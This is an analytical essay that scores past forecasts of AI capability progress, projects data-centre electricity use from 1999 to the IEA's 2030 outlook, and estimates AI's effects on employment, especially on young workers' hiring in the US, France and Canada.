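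AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly all forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, such a problem by 2040.

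Todd's comparison is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because it scores many forecasts for December 2026 in October. AI can pass a low forecast before the deadline, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the deadline arrives. For example, Todd's own median of $225 billion for leading developers' revenue may turn out to be too high, but it won't count as a miss until January. The underestimates in the table are still real, because AI had already passed those forecasts, but the tally of too-slow and too-fast forecasts could become more even by the new year.

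Todd also picked the examples, and company leaders didn't answer the panel's questions, so the ranking compares different groups on different questions. Todd says people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. Taking three times as long as promised is a sizable error, though the panel was often further off in the other direction.

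AI Digest's second survey collected forecasts for 2026, but nobody can score them all until the year is over. Scoring them sooner would distort the results in the same way, by making the people who expected the fastest progress look too accurate.

### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

An older survey shows how long it can take to judge forecasters' accuracy. In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the results, noted that political experts had forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, but suggested that steady trends in AI might help AI experts do better.

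*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) found that the surveyed researchers had done fairly well. They had expected about nine of the milestones to happen by the time of scoring, and Levermore counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.19. It would have been worse, about 0.26, if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to come 1.5 times sooner.

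The researchers' score is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. AI reached 10 of the 32 milestones, or 31%, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. Nobody knew that percentage in 2016, but the comparison suggests that the researchers were much better at guessing how many milestones AI would reach than which ones.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares this survey with a repeat in 2022. In the first survey, six milestones came later than the median forecast and six came earlier. In the 2022 survey, all nine that Alexander could grade came earlier than expected, eight of them so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance. The researchers expected AI to need until 2027 to play poker well enough to win the World Series, though it had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the 2022 survey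 and met five milestones that they had thought were four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. If researchers always answer "about six years", they will look prescient if the survey happens to come at the right time and foolish if it comes six years later. The first survey's good score may have depended partly on when Levermore calculated it. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and it has done so 40 years early.

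### How the choice of questions shapes a score

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and its writers grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones.

Answering "no" to every prediction would have been right 36 times, three more than the report, if the partial ones count as failures. But those answers would be useless to a reader, because the predictions are intentionally about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. Getting 33 right would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, since a forecaster with no special insight would get about 14, but it would be poor if each had a 60% chance. The report gives no probabilities, so we can't tell which case is closer to the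 truth or calculate a Brier score.

A forecaster's score also depends on the mix of subjects. With half credit, the report's predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The last two subjects had only four predictions each, so one different result would change either score a lot. Still, a forecaster could improve their record by leaving out predictions about investment and geopolitics.

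Most of the predictions scored as misses came true after their deadlines. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. This counted as a miss in 2024, but spending on a single model later passed that amount.

### Extending a trend and overruling it

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best direct test of people against a trend line. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend. This is a good result for extrapolation, though many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. The result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that extrapolation would have beaten people on AI benchmarks alone.

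Forecasters who extrapolate must also choose a trend, and several recent misses came from that choice. Sometimes no past trend was fast enough. Many people in the AI Digest survey assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on where AI was heading, likewise finds that investment has outrun even his aggressive projection. The essay also wrongly predicted that open models would fade. The scorecard puts the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the leading models.

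When forecasters had no trend to extend, they made large errors in both directions. They expected far less progress in research mathematics than occurred, and they expected AI to change daily life sooner than it did. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* reports that OpenAI's Altman, who had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 in 2023, admitted in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines" because the economy has so much inertia. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of ten predictions for the year, gives an everyday example. In August, AI seemed to have every skill needed to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but the forecaster wasn't seeing it happen.

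Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities, so some upward correction is probably justified, if it starts from the recent trend. The misses since 2024 are weaker evidence for a correction than their number suggests, because they share a single cause, which is that forecasters were slow to believe progress had sped up. But forecasts in the 2021 and 2022 contests were also too low, before that speedup, so it doesn't explain all of the bias. The AI Digest forecasters who raised their FrontierMath forecasts in response to o3 ended up about 10 points too high.

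## Projections of data-centre electricity use

Forecasters have been projecting computers' electricity use since the 1990s, much longer than they have been projecting benchmark scores. They at first predicted a surge that didn't happen, and later failed to foresee a real one. Most projections now concern data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies store data, run websites, and train and run AI. The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours.

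### Half of the American grid

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article, including its estimate that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data takes about a pound of coal. Its main calculation, quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, estimated that at least 100 million devices on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, used a total of 290 TWh, or 8% of American demand. Adding chip manufacturing and computers that weren't online raised the total to 13%. Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials, quotes this projection on a slide about bad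 forecasts.

For the share to rise from 13% to 50% in ten years, it had to grow by only 14% a year, which is unlikely to have sounded absurd during an internet boom. The starting figure was the bigger problem, because 290 TWh a year spread over 100 million devices implies that the average device drew 330 watts day and night.

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, replied within months. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo about the longer report behind the article, Koomey's team replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data and estimated the internet's total use at about an eighth of Mills's figure, or roughly 1% of American electricity. At 14% annual growth, that share would have reached about 4% a decade later, so most of Huber and Mills's error came from their starting estimate. Trellis cites Koomey's later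 estimate that data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010. This estimate leaves out office PCs, so it isn't exactly comparable with the forecast of half, but it is low enough to rule that forecast out.

The claim spread anyway, and in a later Berkeley Lab rebuttal Koomey complained that an analysis based on "demonstrably incorrect data and flawed logic" had become conventional wisdom. Huber and Mills later projected a share of 30% to 50% in 20 years, according to IEEE Spectrum. That deadline has passed too. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. AI was already pushing the figure up by then.

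### Andrae and Edler's range for 2030

In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015), who worked for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in Sweden, expected data centres to become more efficient, but not fast enough to keep up with data traffic that was growing by about 25% a year. They projected that data centres would use between 3% and 13% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1% in 2010, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. In their middle scenario, data centres would use 2,967 TWh, or 7.5%.

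Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, but it would have to grow by 44% a year to reach Andrae and Edler's middle scenario by 2030. The IEA expects data centres to account for around 3% of global electricity use in 2030, which is at the bottom of Andrae and Edler's range.

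Andrae and Edler stated in their 2015 paper that their worst case depended on efficiency improving too little, but people who quoted the figure tended to omit this condition. Data Center Dynamics traced some alarming numbers circulating in 2021 back to the paper, and found that Andrae had since lowered the projections and thought the old ones were too high.

### Work times energy per unit of work

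A data centre's electricity use E is the amount of computing work W multiplied by the energy e that each unit of work takes:

E = W · e

If computing work grows by a fraction w each year and the energy used per unit of work falls by a fraction s, electricity use is multiplied by (1 + w)(1 − s) each year. A forecaster who considers only the growth in work implicitly assumes that s is zero.

Efficiency gains offset most of the growth in data-centre computing between 2010 and 2018. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) estimates the world's consumption from data on equipment, and Koomey, a co-author, summarises the findings in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Electricity use rose about 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual computers that can share a physical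 server) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Instances therefore grew by about 26% a year while energy per instance fell by about 20% a year, so total electricity use rose by less than 1% a year.

The table starts from 205 TWh in 2018 and shows what different combinations would have produced by 2025.

| Annual growth in work | Annual fall in energy per unit | Electricity use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
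| 26% | 20% | 217 TWh |
| 26% | 10% | 494 TWh |
| 26% | none | 1,034 TWh |
| 40% | 20% | 453 TWh |

Extending only the trend in work would have produced a forecast more than twice the actual 485 TWh, while extending both trends would have produced one less than half of it. When growth in work and efficiency gains nearly cancel, a small change in either rate has a large effect on electricity use. If the annual efficiency gain slips from 20% to 15%, growth in electricity use rises from under 1% a year to 7%. It is also impossible to tell from the total alone which rate changed, since slower efficiency gains (the second row) and faster growth in work (the last row) both give totals close to the actual figure.

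Energy use per compute instance fell to 0.16 of its 2010 level, and two changes roughly account for the fall. First, compute instances grew 6.5-fold while the number of physical servers grew by only 30%, so each server did five times as much work. Better chips let servers do this without drawing much more power. Second, operators wasted less electricity on cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment, fell by 25%. Multiplying a fifth by three quarters gives 0.15, very close to the actual figure.

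Some of these gains have a limit, because PUE can't fall below 1 and a server can't be more than fully used. Masanet's team calculated that the efficiency measures then available could absorb one more doubling of work after 2018. At 26% growth a year, work doubles in three years, so those measures would have been exhausted in about 2021. In Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures* (2020), Masanet warned that energy use could rise sharply later in the decade.

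The same paper criticised simpler analyses, which Data Center Dynamics describes as claiming that data centres' energy use had doubled in a decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Those analyses were wrong about the past, and the paper's method was better. But if consumption follows the IEA's current projection, it will be about three and a half times its 2018 level by 2028, so the simpler analyses may turn out to have the more accurate forecast. That would be mostly luck, because they extrapolated from general demand for data services, and much of the recent surge has come from AI.

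### Flat demand and the arrival of AI servers

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that US data centres' electricity use grew by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010, and 4% from 2010 to 2014. Annual growth in server shipments had dropped from 15% to 3%, partly because companies were moving work from their own server rooms to very large "hyperscale" data centres that use their servers more fully. The report projected another 4% rise by 2020, from 70 TWh to 73 TWh.

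Unlike the 1999 forecast, the 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* modelled efficiency explicitly. It calculated that without any efficiency improvement after 2010, American data centres would have needed over 600 TWh more across the decade. Its other scenarios assumed further efficiency gains, and the most ambitious cut consumption in 2020 to about 40 TWh. Every alternative except the one with efficiency frozen was therefore lower than the main forecast, and none allowed for a new kind of demand.

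The laboratory's 2024 report estimates that consumption held steady at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 (the team had lowered its estimate for 2014), then rose to 76 TWh in 2018, passing the forecast for 2020 two years early. By 2023 it was 176 TWh. Servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, had become numerous enough by 2017 to affect the national total. The old efficiency measures were still working, but they couldn't offset the growth in these servers, which draw much more power than others.

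The 2016 forecast was careful, but it failed because of how bottom-up models are built. Modellers estimate how many machines of each type are running, multiply by the average power each draws, and add cooling and other overheads. This method measures current use well. It also works for the next few years, because manufacturers already have orders, but it can't include machines that nobody has thought of ordering yet.

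Shehabi and colleagues projected electricity use of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, depending on how many GPUs manufacturers ship, how hard operators run them, and how they cool them. The top of the range is almost 1.8 times the bottom, even though the report came out only four years before 2028. That width seems about right, given the team's complaint that hardly anyone in the sector publishes energy data.

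### The IEA's projection for 2030

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report, also bases its global projection on servers, using the industry's near-term shipment projections as its main input and adjusting for demand and supply constraints. In the central case, data-centre electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or about 15% a year. Consumption by servers with AI chips grows by 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers.

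That projection has held up well so far. Growth in 2025 was 17%, and in April 2026 the IEA revised its 2030 figure to 950 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects consumption of 1,000 TWh by 2030. Reaching that level from 485 TWh requires growth of just under 16% a year. The three figures for 2030 are within 6% of one another, although forecasts of AI capability moved by years over the same period. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States is on the low side. If growth is steady, it implies about 320 TWh in 2028, slightly below the bottom of Shehabi and colleagues' range.

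The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025* explains that the IEA's Current Policies Scenario covers only laws and regulations already in place, whereas Stated Policies also includes measures that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted. Like the climate panel's baselines, both scenarios leave out policies that governments haven't yet proposed, so the projection could not be faulted for missing because of an unexpected ban on new data centres.

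Policy is only one driver of data-centre demand, and probably not the main one. A stated-policies scenario doesn't determine how quickly people adopt AI, how efficient chips become, or whether investors keep funding it. The IEA has to estimate those separately, and the policy assumption doesn't excuse errors in those estimates. In 2025 it explored these factors with three alternative cases. The central figure below is derived from the agency's statement that the Lift-Off Case is about 45% higher.

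| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer supply problems | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Industry projections, adjusted for constraints | Nearly 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, better hardware and software | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

Unlike the American scenarios of 2016, these include one with more demand than the central case, but all of them are lower than a simple extrapolation. Another five years of 15% growth after 2030 would take consumption to about 1,900 TWh in 2035, more than in the Lift-Off Case. In the central case, growth drops to under 5% a year after 2030. The agency assumes this slowdown and may well be right, but in April 2026 it acknowledged that demand after 2030 could be higher than in any of its cases.

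Efficiency is the hardest part to project. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI query, those queries would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. But people are also moving to video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request. If 1% of requests switch to a use that takes 1,000 times as much energy, the average energy per request rises elevenfold, which cancels a year's tenfold improvement. The e in the formula is an average over a mix of tasks, so it can rise even while the energy needed for each task falls.

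### Limits on how fast the industry can build

The IEA's projection has probably been stable because supply bottlenecks, rather than demand, currently limit growth. The agency cites delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging (the last stage of chip production), and says these hold down its outlook. It expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027.

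A company can have a data centre running in two or three years, but new transmission lines usually take much longer. Some American developers are therefore planning their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA calculates that, for a reliable supply, they would have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centres need. Gas turbines are also scarce. The agency expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives the agency's estimate that another 120 gigawatts of data centres will open by then, on top of about 120 now. The 10-gigawatt training run that Epoch AI projects for 2030 would take about 4% of the combined 240 gigawatts.

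Bottlenecks make a projection safer for a few years, because a surge in demand can't raise consumption if nobody can build the data centres, but they offer less protection against a fall. The IEA points out that the industry now depends on capital markets because companies can no longer fund all their investments themselves, so a loss of investor confidence could slow construction even after chips and grid connections become plentiful.

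### Grid requests that count the same project twice

Electric utilities often forecast demand by adding up requests from customers who want to connect. This can greatly overstate demand from data centres. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500-megawatt data centre and applies to four utilities to see which can connect it first. Each utility adds 500 megawatts to its forecast, and a regional planner who adds up the forecasts gets 2,000. If there is a 60% chance that the developer builds the data centre, the expected capacity is 300 megawatts. Data centres also rarely run at full power. Shehabi and colleagues assume an average of 50%, and the IEA's global figures for capacity and consumption imply about the same. The expected average load is then 150 megawatts, or 7.5% of the planner's figure.

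Requests from large users, mostly data centres, to connect to the Texas grid rose from about 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026, according to the state's grid operator, ERCOT. The record for electricity demand in Texas is 85 gigawatts, and the world's data centres have a combined capacity of about 120. The IEA says that planned data-centre capacity in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeds what the local grids can support, and that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

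The growth of a queue for grid connections is an especially poor trend to extrapolate. A long wait gives developers a reason to apply early and in several places, which makes the queue longer. A rule change can also shrink it suddenly. If a utility starts asking for a large deposit, speculative applicants will withdraw, and a forecast based on the queue will fall even though nobody's real plans have changed.

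Counting servers avoids this error, as Shehabi and colleagues point out, because a manufacturer ships each machine only once. Satellite images also help, and the IEA has used them to follow 93 large AI data centres, whose combined capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts and should reach about 50 when they are finished. But a utility in Virginia can't use a national server count to decide where to put a transmission line, and by the time a building site is visible by satellite, it may be too late to start building the line. The utility still has to work from requests, and requiring a deposit is probably the cheapest way to find out which of them are serious.

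## Projections of AI's effect on jobs and everyday work

Most projections of AI's effect on employment begin with exposure, a rating of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Forecasters then assume that some share of employers will adopt AI, and work out how many jobs would change or disappear. They risk overestimating job losses when they treat every task AI could do as work that people will lose.

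### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* describes a recent index of jobs' exposure to AI, built by economists at the business school HEC Paris and the Banque de France, the French central bank. The economists had AI agents rate 16,740 skills from 0 to 5 by how well the generative AI of April 2026 could perform them alone, then lowered the ratings of skills that need human contact or expertise gained through experience. On the final scale of 0 to 100, accounting clerks score 99, secretaries 94 and childminders 1. An accounting assistant scores about four times as high as a finance director, though both do the same share of their work on a computer. Most of that difference comes from the deduction for expertise and human contact, which is a judgement about what AI can't replace.

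To get from exposure to jobs, a forecaster needs at least three more numbers. In a simple version,

hours saved = exposure × adoption × time saved on exposed tasks

change in employment = (1 + growth in output) × (1 − hours saved) − 1

The table shows the change in jobs in a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 workers, where AI could help with 60% of the work and halves the time that work takes.

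| Share of employers adopting AI | Output unchanged | Output up 10% | Output up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15,000 | −6,500 | +2,000 |
| 80% | −24,000 | −16,400 | −8,800 |

The exposure rating is the same in all six cases. Cheaper work can raise output by attracting more customers, but not always by enough to save the jobs. Insee (2026), France's statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States while the industry's value added has risen.

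The most famous exposure estimate is Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's, from 2013. They and a group of AI researchers judged whether computers could do 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. Frey and Osborne classed occupations as high risk if their probability of automation was above 70%, and these employed 47% of American workers. They suggested that these jobs might be automatable within "a decade or two", but didn't estimate how many employers would automate them. Many people took the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

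"The Future of Employment" (2013) has done badly as a forecast of job losses. American payrolls have grown by about a sixth since it was published. The number of bank tellers, whose jobs were given a 98% probability of being automatable, did fall, but there were more accountants and auditors, at 94%, in 2023 than ten years earlier. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reviewed occupations that commentators had said were at risk and found little sign that job losses were accelerating.

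Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also held up poorly. They gave developers of software applications only about a 4% chance of being automatable, but programming is now among the occupations where young people's hiring has fallen most. Erdil saw this weakness in forecasts based on what computers can already do.

### Amodei's warning about unemployment

In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in an interview with Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030.

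The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei spoke, although HRD America reported that hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. A 10% rate would mean roughly ten million more unemployed people.

That could still happen by Amodei's deadline, which is more than 40 months away. After December 2007, unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in 22 months. But the early end of his range has passed without the predicted rise, and the warning is hard to score because "could" isn't a probability. Amodei also didn't specify how quickly employers would have to adopt AI for the warning to come true. It would be more useful if it included an intermediate sign, such as hiring for entry-level office work falling well before total employment does.

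### A 19% gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence of AI's effect on young workers' jobs. It uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of their tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three.

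Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% doesn't mean AI has destroyed 19% of these jobs. In November 2022, 57% of the young workers were in the more exposed occupations, so the changes for every 100 young workers are as follows.

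| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 57 | 50.7 |
| Less exposed | 43 | 47.3 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

If the exposed occupations had grown by 10% like the rest, they would have had 62.7 workers, 12 more than they actually had. But they lost only about six workers, and the total across both groups fell by two. The gap between the groups also widens when someone who would once have become a junior programmer becomes a nurse instead, because the exposed group has one worker fewer and the other has one more, even though no job has disappeared. If AI had only moved ten people out of 100 exposed jobs and into 100 others, the groups would have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%.

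Nobody knows how many young people would have had jobs without AI. If their employment would otherwise have grown by 6%, as employment did across the whole sample, the shortfall is about eight jobs per hundred instead of two.

Most of the adjustment also came from firms hiring fewer new people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

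It is less clear whether AI caused this. Rising interest rates don't seem to explain it, since adjusting for them leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups at about 18%. The pattern also remains when technology firms are excluded. The best evidence that AI is a cause is that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, and didn't fall in the same way in occupations where people use it for help with tasks.

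Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate from 18% to 9%, and in a second sample it shrinks to a statistically insignificant 6%. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. It may also remove the effect of an unrelated shock to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and the data aren't enough to separate the two.

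Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, they rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and have since fallen by about 30. The fall had reversed the boom by November 2022 and then continued.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's customers. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the government's American Community Survey, where it could have been zero. In professional, information and financial services, the difference was over 20 points in both sources. The sources differ mainly on education, health and public administration, and the Census Bureau's changes to its survey weights may account for some of that. So the decline in young people's office jobs looks real, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure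 to all young Americans.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. If half of those exposed jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, total employment would fall by less than 3% and unemployment would rise to about 7%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but the 10% to 20% unemployment Amodei warned of would almost certainly require heavy job losses among experienced staff, which haven't appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

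### Fewer hires in France, less clear results in Canada

French data show a similar fall in hiring. Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, combines administrative hiring records with the bank's survey of firms. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* gives the main figures. From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Among young developers and computer engineers, they fell 42%. Hires on all contracts fell 22.1% in the exposed occupations and rose 1% in the least exposed, so a switch to temporary contracts doesn't fully explain the drop in permanent hires.

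According to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*, the drop in hiring in exposed occupations amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent hires in a year. That doesn't mean there are 75,000 fewer jobs, because young people also left their jobs less often. The number of permanent contracts ending in these occupations fell 23%.

Suppose a group of 100 exposed workers used to gain 20 permanent staff a year and lose 20. After the two declines, it would gain 14.3 and lose 15.4, so it would shrink by only about one worker a year, but a young person looking for a first job would find far fewer openings.

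Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* adds that nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms studied said they used AI intensively. Hiring of young people had weakened more at these firms than at the others, but their total employment hadn't fallen significantly by comparison. The bank measured AI use only in early 2026, after the differences in hiring had appeared, so it can't establish that AI caused them.

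In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with less exposure to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for employees aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. In coding-intensive jobs the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, suggests that firms may have over-hired during the pandemic.

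The Canadian age group includes many teenagers and students, so it could easily hide a problem confined to new graduates. The Bank of Canada found that, compared with before the pandemic, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work relative to those in less exposed ones. It found no such difference in how often people lose or leave their jobs. Its comparison starts in 2019, so it also includes changes from before ChatGPT. The Canadian data are therefore decent evidence against large job losses so far, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect on graduates.

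### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Counting layoffs seems a more direct way to measure AI's effect on jobs than comparing occupations. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month.

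The count of AI layoffs depends on the reasons companies give. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons. Other firms may cut jobs because of AI without saying so. More importantly, the count leaves out people companies never hired, and the American and French studies both find that firms have adjusted mainly by hiring less. The number of AI layoffs could therefore stay small even if first jobs became much harder to find.

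Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The difference between this figure and the layoffs wouldn't be AI's net effect on employment, because the layoffs are a total over three and a half years, and many of those people have presumably found other work, whereas the construction figure is for jobs that exist now. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to retrain quickly as an electrician.

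### Benchmark hours and working hours

In May 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they could do tasks that take people about that long. Epoch AI asked why employment hadn't changed more. For example, billions of people still write emails, even though most emails take less than an hour to write.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that benchmark-based estimates greatly overstate the length of task AI can complete at work. Using data from Google and OpenAI, Naam estimates that the length of task AI completes with 80% success is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are about six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

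Those estimates come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours, though, not from direct measurement. The conversion assumes that every five points double the 80% horizon. METR's last direct measurement on its old tasks was about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. If the conversion doesn't hold for newer models, it causes some of the discrepancy, and the difference between tests and work explains less of it.

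The two sets of hours also probably refer to different people. METR times outsiders, whereas the companies' figures presumably refer to staff who know the work. METR found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, so dividing the benchmark estimates by 5 and by 18 gives a rough range for how long insiders would take.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based estimate | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |
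| The same estimate in an insider's time | 30 to 105 minutes | 20 to 75 minutes |
| Internal work | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |

The remaining gap is a factor of two to eight, which is still substantial but much smaller than 33 or 41. If the starting point is METR's measured three hours, an insider's time would be 10 to 37 minutes, and the gap would nearly disappear. That comparison favors the benchmarks because it uses a model from the spring.

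The 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose one task in ten fails because the instructions are unclear. AI would then have to succeed at 89% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. With the success curve typical of METR's models in 2025, this would cut the 80% horizon by more than half, but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. Naam's adjustment should remove much of this problem for OpenAI, though it requires guessing how many failures weren't caused by the model.

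The benchmark and the company data measure different things, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of whether METR made a mistake. Naam's stronger evidence is the slower growth inside OpenAI, which a fixed difference in speed between outsiders and insiders can't explain. A change in the tasks could explain it, since researchers may give better models harder work, but the benchmark trend would then still be a poor guide to workplace results.

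No single time horizon describes a whole job. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. An office worker may need to write a report, find a figure in a hard-to-use program and persuade a colleague to approve the report. If AI does only the writing, the job changes, but someone still has to find the figure and get the approval.

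### Adoption and revenue

Companies can adopt AI quickly even when its effects on employment are slow. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms from February to April 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The share ranged from 64% among the smallest of these firms to more than 80% among those with at least 500 employees. The survey excluded wholesale and retail trade.

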